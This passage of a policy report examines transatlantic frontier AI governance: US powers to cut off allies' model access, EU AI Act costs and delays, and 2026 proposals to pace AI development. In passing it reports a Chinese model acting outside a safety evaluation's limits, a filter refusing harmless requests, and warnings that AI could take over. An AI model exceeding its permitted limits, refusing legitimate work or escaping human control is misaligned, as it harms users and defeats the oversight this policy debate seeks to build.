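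Giving users notice before cutting off their access is harder to arrange. A warning could give an attacker several more days with a dangerous model, but an abrupt shutdown could interrupt a hospital's security team during a search for flaws. A scheme could allow immediate suspension in an emergency, but the suspension would expire after, say, 72 hours unless US officials gave the partner's government written reasons. In less urgent cases, users could get a week's notice. Officials could also suspend only the affected version, so that a weakness in a public model did not automatically disrupt vetted users of a different version.

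Governments would need a shared test of what counts as an emergency. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with the bypass than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn the bypass into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

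According to Anthropic, the June report would have scored low on the first question. Another evaluator might disagree, so the scale would be more useful if someone other than the developer applied it.

Disputes would also need a forum that could act within days. A foreign customer could sue in an American court, but judges often defer to the government on national security, and some of the evidence may be classified. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, linked to the planned cybersecurity recognition agreement. It argues that existing international export-control bodies are too large and slow because they decide by consensus. A working group could not overrule a US president. Its main value would be that officials with security clearance from both sides could examine the evidence and expose a weak case early.

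### American control and European alternatives

Washington's case for keeping the final decision is based on speed and secrecy. American companies build the models, and US agencies may have intelligence that they cannot share. A hostile state could also steal an account from any partner, so each new one adds risk. If a model proved far more dangerous than expected, waiting for 27 EU governments to agree would be reckless.

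The case for withholding a model from allies is stronger for Mythos than for Fable. The most capable Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable can, but are unlikely to match Mythos soon, according to the German Marshall Fund. Withholding Mythos could therefore deny an attacker capabilities that are hard to get elsewhere. Allies refused access to Fable, however, could turn to models that Washington cannot control.

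The United States also needs its allies. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea supply essential equipment and components for making advanced chips, and the German Marshall Fund argues that export controls for frontier AI will not work without them. These governments have less reason to enforce American restrictions on China if the United States can use the same powers to cut off their own hospitals' access to American models without warning.

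For Europe, a guarantee of access would be much cheaper and quicker than building a rival to Mythos. But a US president could suspend it on national security grounds, in exactly the kind of crisis it was meant for. Time limits on suspensions and a duty to give reasons would make a careless or political cut-off harder to sustain, though they would not remove the risk.

Europeans would not need an American company's permission to use a European model, and France's Mistral AI gives the EU a base to build on. But the German Marshall Fund considers full technological sovereignty neither achievable nor practical. A European rival to Mythos would also raise the same questions about access within Europe. If a French company built it, the French government would have to decide whether a Polish or American power company could use it.

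Europe can protect itself from a short interruption without matching the most capable models. Agencies and essential services could keep a weaker model running on computers in Europe, under their own control, and negotiate access to the strongest American models for the hardest work. This backup would have been useful during the 19 days between the directive and Fable's return. In a longer cut-off, it would become less useful as attackers gained better models.

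## Weighing safety duties against competitiveness

If Europe wants capable models of its own, it has to ask whether its safety rules make them harder to build. American officials and some large technology companies say they do. They argue that the rules are expensive to follow, keep new products out of Europe and drive investors away, and that customers don't reward companies for being safe. The direct cost of the frontier-model duties looks small for a leading developer and much larger for a newcomer. Shortages of capital and computing power are probably a bigger obstacle for Europe than these costs.

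### What the duties cost a developer

The EU's Code of Practice does not estimate the cost of its safety chapter, stating only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* points out.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, put a price on an early draft of the AI Act. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it counted three extra costs:

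- **Internal testing:** about €644,000, for five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for just over five months.
- **Outside evaluation:** about €410,000.
- **Documentation and quality management:** €360,000.

The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the almost €2 billion the group thought a developer would have to invest. Most of that investment was the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models, so a training budget is a fairer comparison. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the training programmes behind 2026's frontier models. At about $1.10 to the euro, the duties would cost $1.6 million, or 0.3% of a $500 million budget.

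The share is larger for a smaller European company that trains a model just above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. By The Future Society's method, testing and paperwork for this model cost about $1.1 million, since testing takes less time but the paperwork costs the same. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. If cost is proportional to compute, the smaller model costs about $10 million to train. The Future Society also includes about $46 million for a year of staff costs, though a small laboratory might spend less.

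| Developer | Budget | Estimated cost of duties | Share of budget | Share if the duties cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading company, 10^26 operations** | $500 million | $1.6 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| **Smaller company, 10^25 operations, computing and staff** | $56 million | $1.1 million | 1.9% | 19% |
| **Smaller company, 10^25 operations, computing only** | $10 million | $1.1 million | 11% | More than 100% |

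The last column matters because the final Code includes work that the 2023 estimate left out, such as protecting the model's weights against theft, updating reports every six months and reporting incidents. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what all this work costs. Even at ten times the 2023 estimate, the cost would be unlikely to stop a leading company from building a model, but it could stop the smaller company.

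Leading companies also have less new work to do. The European think tank interface notes that the Code's safety framework mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. Mistral AI had published no such policy by December 2025, so it probably had more left to do. A European company can avoid most of this work by keeping its models below the threshold, unless the Commission designates one anyway.

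The American figures are lower and less reliable. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000, about 0.1% of a $500 million training budget. Estimates from language models are a poor substitute for a company's accounts, and legislators later rewrote the bill. But Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no reason to understate its cost.

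The AI Act can be a heavy burden for small firms through its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance for one such system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards. For a start-up with $5 million in annual revenue, the initial cost is 12% of a year's sales. Repealing the Act's duties on frontier models would not lower these costs, because the high-risk rules are separate.

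Regulators can also reduce the burden on companies without giving up the testing. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should provide useful information about risk without being excessively burdensome. The Code already applies this idea by letting a company do less for a model that is similarly safe to one it has assessed before.

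### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several AI products, and companies have often blamed European law. The best-known cases from 2025 involve privacy and competition rules more than the AI Act:

| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta AI**, a chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | United States, 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Ireland's privacy regulator had asked Meta to delay training on users' posts |
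| **Apple Intelligence** on iPhones | October 2024 | Around the start of April 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms |
| **Llama 4**, Meta's downloadable models that can read images | April 2025 | The licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta had earlier called European regulation unpredictable |
| **ChatGPT agent**, which operates a computer for its user | July 2025 | Later that summer | OpenAI said it was still working on access |
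| **Live Translation** on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | The Digital Markets Act's rules on working with rivals' products |

Meta's complaint about unpredictable regulation could have covered the AI Act, but its main dispute at the time was over training on Europeans' data. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, after four of the five products had launched elsewhere, though companies may have been cautious because they knew the duties were coming. Companies also choose which reasons to give, and Apple was campaigning against the Digital Markets Act when it blamed that law for its delays.

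A delay does not always harm the public either. Meta used the time to launch a version not trained on European users' posts. A three-month wait for translated conversations also matters much less than the same wait for a model that a bank needs to find flaws in its software.

Washington caused the most serious interruption of 2026, the 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable. The EU's Code, by contrast, imposes no waiting period before launch, so a developer that prepares its documents during training has little reason to release a model later in the EU than in the United States.

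### Capital, computing power and the weight of other rules

*The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, concludes that the compliance burden people attribute to the AI Act comes mainly from the combined effect of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's privacy law), industry-specific rules and the policies of individual member states.

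In health care, for example, a company that builds software to read medical scans needs a lawful basis under the GDPR to use patients' records, must follow the European Health Data Space's rules on sharing them, and must validate and supervise its system under the AI Act. Medical-device law may also apply. The Atlantic Council (2026) warns that sending European data abroad to build a pooled global dataset has become a legal liability. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but the company must satisfy them all at once, and lawyers in two member states may read the same rule differently.

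On the other side, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, treated regulation as a significant obstacle in his widely cited 2024 report on European competitiveness. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of government affairs, has attacked the EU's "complex, overlapping rules", according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. But his complaint about overlap fits Giambertoni's explanation quite well.

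The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* puts more weight on problems outside the law: fragmented capital markets, energy costs, the loss of talented staff, and poor access to computing power and data. It argues that the AI Act can hardly explain Europe's lag because many of its provisions have not yet taken effect. This argument is only partly convincing, because an investor who expects to hold shares in a company for ten years will consider laws that take effect in two. The fund also based its findings on study-tour meetings with officials, researchers and businesses, so they are informed opinion rather than a measurement of lost investment.

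History supports the fund's view. Google bought DeepMind, then Britain's most promising AI laboratory, in 2014, ten years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Britain still has no general AI statute and has not produced an independent rival to OpenAI or Anthropic. Giambertoni also finds that private American capital is reshaping AI infrastructure in EU countries, so European law has not deterred all investors. However, data centre owners do not have the duties of model developers, so this investment is weak evidence of how investors see European laboratories.

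The estimated cost of the safety duties is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for such a model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, or grown about 0.34% a day. For a company with a $500 million training budget, one day's growth is $1.7 million, slightly more than the estimated cost of the duties. If the EU abolished them, a European company trying to keep up with the frontier would save about as much as its training costs grow in one day. If the duties cost ten times as much, the savings would cover nine days' growth.

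### The case for speed

In Paris in 2025, Vice President Vance made the best-known argument for putting speed first. He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by handwringing about safety".

A short delay caused by safety duties can grow into a permanent gap, because a company that releases a good model early earns money, attracts engineers and buys more chips. Rules written for one generation of models may also be wrong for the next. A country without leading developers has less influence over how safe the technology is. This became clear in June, when officials in Washington decided whether Europeans could use Fable.

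In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to suit one's own business, and said the resulting state laws were harming start-ups. The cost estimates give some support to his claim about start-ups, since a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. But California and New York exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from writing safety frameworks, so most of the work falls on large developers such as Anthropic. Meta, one of the richest companies in the industry, has refused to sign the EU's Code, which is some evidence against the idea that the Code mainly protects rich companies.

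Vance and Sacks have good evidence for their claim that energy, chips and capital determine who leads, but much less evidence that safety tests are what holds companies back. A government can approve power stations quickly and still require a developer to check whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

### Whether proof of safety wins customers

Supporters of regulation reply that safety can be an advantage. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups in EU policymaking, said in *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) that Europe should make reliability and trustworthiness its "defining strengths". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that hacking incidents and rogue AI undermine trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*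 (2026).

There is a sound economic reason to expect rules to help. A hospital that buys a chatbot cannot inspect the model for itself. If a careful developer and a careless one make the same promises, the hospital has no reason to pay more for the careful developer's product, so that developer cannot recover the cost of its extra work. A reliable outside check would let the hospital tell the two developers apart.

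The EU's frontier rules give buyers little information about safety, because the full reports are confidential and nobody certifies the models. A buyer who wanted to pay for safety would still struggle to compare two models.

There is little data on what customers do. The EESC's statement is a political position unsupported by sales figures. According to the European Commission, more than 180 organisations had signed its code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026. That shows that many companies see some benefit in signing, perhaps because it makes compliance easier, but not that signing has won them customers. Researchers could learn more by comparing the sales and prices of similar products before and after one of them passed an independent test.

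Safety affects sales most clearly through public purchasing. The German Marshall Fund notes that White House guidelines require American agencies to manage the risks of some AI uses, and that the Commission offers model contract terms for public bodies that buy AI. A supplier that cannot meet such conditions loses the contract. Governments could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how often they reject bids for this reason.

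Customers may also dislike safeguards that get in their way, as Fable's new filter does when it refuses harmless requests. A bank has a direct interest in a model that does not leak its data, but it gains little from a model that refuses to help with a pathogen, because the harm would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The case for rules on severe risks therefore does not depend on whether customers will pay for safety. If they won't pay to protect strangers, a law may be the only way to make companies provide that protection.

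### What the AI Omnibus postponed

The EU responded to the pressure by delaying parts of the AI Act. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 in a package called the AI Omnibus. The package is part of a wider effort to simplify EU law, which had produced ten such packages, on subjects from farming to defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

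The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents national governments, approved them on 29 June. The EU published the final text as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)).

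| Duties | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses**, such as hiring and some biometric systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI inside regulated products** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| **General-purpose and frontier models** | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | No change |
| **New bans** on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

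The stated reason for the delay was that companies were waiting for technical standards explaining how to comply, and those standards were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. It is hard to defend fining a small firm for failing to follow instructions that do not exist yet. But the delay also makes job applicants wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection against biased hiring systems.

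Legislators kept the frontier-model duties and gave the AI Office more to enforce, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. An official investigating a chatbot can therefore examine the product and its underlying model together.

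On the available cost estimates, this was a reasonable choice. The Omnibus gave relief to thousands of ordinary businesses, for which one high-risk system can be expensive, and kept the rules for a few developers with very large budgets. The German Marshall Fund reports that civil-society groups object to the change of direction, and warns that the change also creates uncertainty for business. A company that spent $600,000 preparing for August 2026 has lost some of its advantage over a rival that waited.

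### The federal order against state laws

In the United States, the conflict is between the federal government and the states. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to "check the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States". He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept those laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so overriding these laws would take Congress or a court.

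The order responds to concern that companies will have to follow 50 different sets of rules. ACT (2025), a trade group for app developers, points to Colorado's AI law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and argues that similar laws in every state would overwhelm small businesses. Having to follow different rules in each state is a serious problem for a small company that sells hiring software nationwide.

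Differences between state laws are a smaller problem for frontier developers, because the states have copied one another. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, as Mondaq reported. The legislators did so in March 2026. The two laws still set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter one.

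Nearly a year on, the order has not stopped the frontier-model laws in California, New York or Illinois. It may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from passing similar laws, but that would be hard to detect. New York's final version was milder than the bill its legislators first passed, but the wish to match California explains that at least as well as pressure from Washington.

The federal government's actions also weaken its argument about costs. When it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, the company lost 19 days of sales of its most capable public model. That probably cost far more than a year of reports to California and New York.

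### Tariff threats over technology fines

European officials also have to consider what enforcement could cost industries unrelated to AI. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act. Soares reported that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

This threat could matter more than any compliance cost. The EU sells more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so each extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to about €5 billion a year, more than five times the Google fine. European carmakers and American buyers would pay much of that, so they have a reason to lobby for leniency towards technology companies.

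The record does not show that the threats have changed the frontier-model rules. The trade deal the two sides reached in summer 2025 did not mention digital regulation, according to CEPA, although the Trump administration had complained about it for months. A year later, the Commission announced the Google fine. It then began enforcing the AI Act's model duties on schedule and sent developers its first formal requests within weeks.

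Officials could still yield to pressure by delaying a case against OpenAI or Anthropic to protect trade talks, and the public might never learn why. The AI Act's fines can reach billions of euros for the largest companies, so the first fine would test the Commission's resolve more than an information request has.

### The Dublin summit

EU leaders held their first strategic discussion devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about advanced AI. Competitiveness led the agenda, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

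The leaders spent much of the meeting on money and infrastructure. A note prepared for them, described in EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026), said that non-European companies supply key parts of Europe's AI, including computing, cloud services, chips and advanced models. It tied any improvement to public and private investment, new infrastructure and affordable clean energy. The German Marshall Fund lists similar problems for Europe.

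Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU was planning seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for developing advanced models, and expected to raise about €30 billion for them. She estimated that Europe's wider plans for technological independence would need at least €500 billion (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). The gigafactory money would cover about 6% of that. Stanciuc reported that the gigafactories had stalled because member states were fighting over competitiveness spending in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. The leaders did not say how governments and private investors would divide the cost.

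Safety was also on the agenda. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, called for supervision and international cooperation, and said afterwards that "without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed". The published accounts mention no decision to weaken or strengthen the frontier-model duties. The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

Demand for lighter rules continues. On 30 November, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI strategy presented a plan to the Commission that called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, and warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)). The EU can simplify a rule within that time, as the Omnibus showed, but it will be much harder to build seven gigafactories whose funding its members have not yet agreed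 on.

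## Deciding whether to slow development

While European leaders were looking for money to catch up, many of the people who build frontier models spent the second half of 2026 asking governments to help slow the technology down. Most of them wanted "pacing", in which developers keep improving their models, but more slowly and under conditions. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has backed the idea, and President Trump has rejected it. By early December, neither the EU nor the United States had written it into law. The delays Anthropic adopted on its own would probably hold back the most dangerous capabilities by days or weeks.

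### Pacing, pausing and banning

The main worry behind the proposals is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies already use models to write research code and filter training data. As models take over more of this work, each generation could help produce the next one faster, until people no longer understand or control what they are building.

Pacing would limit the speed of that process. A pause would stop development for a time, and a ban would outlaw a kind of system, usually with no end date. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, a company that has to wait 60 days before using a new model in research is briefly pausing one use of one model.

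*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It argued that the world might need more time and had no way to get it, because no company or country would slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

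Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him the same day.

### The proposals and their terms

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for legislation published on 30 November, proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training or internally using a new frontier model. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

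Much of this resembles what the EU's Code of Practice already asks of companies that sign it. The new element is a "speed limit". After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still sell the model or use it for other work in the meantime, if it had met the other conditions.

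OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing its lead.

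The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late, but defining precursors broadly makes that objection harder to answer. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

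| Proposal | What it would restrict | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| **Employees' letter** | Nothing at first; it requests the tools for a slowdown | Not specified |
| **Amodei's plan** | Using a much stronger model to build the next one; any training or release that poses an unacceptable risk | 60 to 90 days at first for the wait; until the risk is acceptable for the rest |
| **OpenAI's memo** | Crossing set levels of intelligence relative to humans | Until the laboratory proves its safeguards |
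| **AI Futures Project** | All AI research and development, then its pace under an international deal | Many years |
| **Sanders-Casar bill** | Superintelligence, its listed precursors and advanced development | The ban has no end date |

### What Anthropic's delays achieve

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for the first 14 days after training.

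The six-week postponement probably slows progress much less than the 14-day wait, even though it is longer. The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of both using its model of how automation could speed up AI research. Lifland reports that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks and can improve methods that they will use in January. The 14-day wait affects the research itself and applies to every new model.

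| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| **60- to 90-day wait** | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Their figures come from the same forecasting model as Lifland's, so they aren't independent confirmation.

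Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is so small because researchers carry on during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach the levels he fears. If all research stopped for 14 days in each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Since research goes on, the real delay would be well below that. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50, and he now thinks 85 would be more accurate.

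Amodei himself wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed legal minimum are both far shorter than these estimates, so his plan would have to rely on the agency's discretion to extend the wait and on the power to block dangerous training.

If Anthropic's staff use its postponement to spend six weeks fixing real security weaknesses, the next model will be safer even if it is barely delayed. The company has not yet shown what its staff achieved in that time. VandeHei and Allen relay reporting that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to go beyond a postponement and stop training new models.

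### Where Brussels, London and Washington stand

Von der Leyen spoke about pacing AI development in her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September. She pointed out that the chief executives of the most advanced companies were themselves calling for a slowdown on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, as quoted in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). She promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security.

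Von der Leyen also said she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how to support the industry's efforts, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She gave no date and named no companies, as Stanciuc noted in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (2026). There appears to be no public report that the meeting had taken place by early December. The Dublin summit in November was a different meeting.

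Her speech drew criticism. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but said Brussels had no credible answer if a developer could not show that its system remained under human control. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported a mixed response from members of the Parliament, with sceptics noting that most leading developers are based elsewhere.

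The British position is less specific. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the London-based Google DeepMind, endorsed the call on 30 November. A government could accept that principle without slowing development, so the call doesn't yet amount to support for pacing.

According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Trump wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and presented his own leadership and regulatory powers as enough protection. He chose self-regulation over a slowdown. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers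 of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

Congress may be more receptive to AI legislation from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

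### The race argument

The usual argument against slowing down works only if three claims are true: other developers, above all in China, will not slow down; the American lead is so short that even a modest delay could lose it; and losing the lead would be worse than the risks of going fast.

**Others will not slow down.** This objection is largely true of American companies. The employees said so in their letter, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown. But a federal law would bind all of them at once, so the main difficulty is China. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of forecasts from the think tank CEPA, predicted little agreement. One contributor, Kevin Allison, expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for further talks, because the two governments define "risk"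 differently and Beijing's main concern is to protect the Communist Party.

He was about right. The White House moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but neither side agreed to any slowdown. Chinese officials also have reasons to worry. The German Marshall Fund notes that Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation. Since Trump rejects a slowdown, nobody has tested whether China would accept a mutual one. The first step describes the present fairly well, but it is weak evidence of how China would respond to an American offer.

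**The United States has a short lead over China.** Estimates of its size depend on the measure, and the gap looks large in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Released models look much closer in ability, since the best Chinese ones reportedly do most of what Anthropic's Fable can. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland gives no figure for the lead but says it is nowhere near the "many years" of slowdown that he thinks safety requires.

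If the lead over China were nine months and China did not slow down at all, a 60- to 90-day wait would, on the AI Futures Project's estimates, use up three and a half to five months of it by the time AI could do nearly all office work. That would be a serious loss, but China would still be behind, whereas a delay of several years would put it ahead. A short lead is therefore a good argument against a long slowdown by one country, but a much weaker one against Amodei's waiting period. Lifland also sees the short lead as the reason to seek a deal with Beijing.

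The length of the American lead isn't fixed, either. Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips and supports three bills to tighten them. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. If he is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and slowing frontier development in the United States would also slow some Chinese companies.

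**Losing would be worse than the risk.** This step depends on a comparison that people rarely spell out. A delay is worth its cost if

*a* × (harm from losing control of AI) > *b* × (harm from China taking the lead)

where *a* is how much the delay reduces the chance of losing control and *b* is how much it raises the chance that China leads. If a delay cut the first chance by two percentage points and raised the second by ten, it would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who fears human extinction will think it is far more than five times as bad. Someone who thinks loss of control is close to impossible will put *a* near zero, and then no delay is worth much.

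Experts disagree widely about the size of that risk. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at the US AI Safety Institute, warned in November that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. In a review the same month, METR rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low. The two judgements are compatible, because Christiano was talking about models that don't exist yet, but neither gives a government a number to put into the formula.

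The third step also assumes that whoever leads will control the result. If nobody knows how to control a self-improving system, an American one could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. The race argument is strongest for ordinary military and economic advantage, which does go to the leader, and weakest for loss of control, the danger that most worries advocates of pacing.

### Checking that developers have slowed down

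Even governments that wanted to slow down would need to know that others were doing the same. A large training run needs a vast data centre and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders have some chance of noticing. A waiting period before a company uses a new model for research is much harder to check, because a company that has already started using the new model looks the same from outside as one that is still using the old one.

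Embedded evaluators could check this in the United States by looking at which models researchers use. China is unlikely to let foreigners do the same in its laboratories, and the United States is unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. A hotline was easier to agree on than a limit partly because it requires no inspections.

Companies could also exploit the wording of a rule. Amodei's wait would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips and hours without judging how capable or safe a model is. They would still have to separate research from serving customers, which often happens on the same machines.

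### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in 2025, said the same of Amodei's November plan. This time he said the plan would not work at all for the many firms that build small custom models. Some critics on the left share his suspicion, though they want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no rules are needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

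The details of the plan partly answer the concern that Anthropic is protecting itself. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give followers time to catch up. Amodei also says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him about both state law and liability. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask Congress to override the states and limit its liability.

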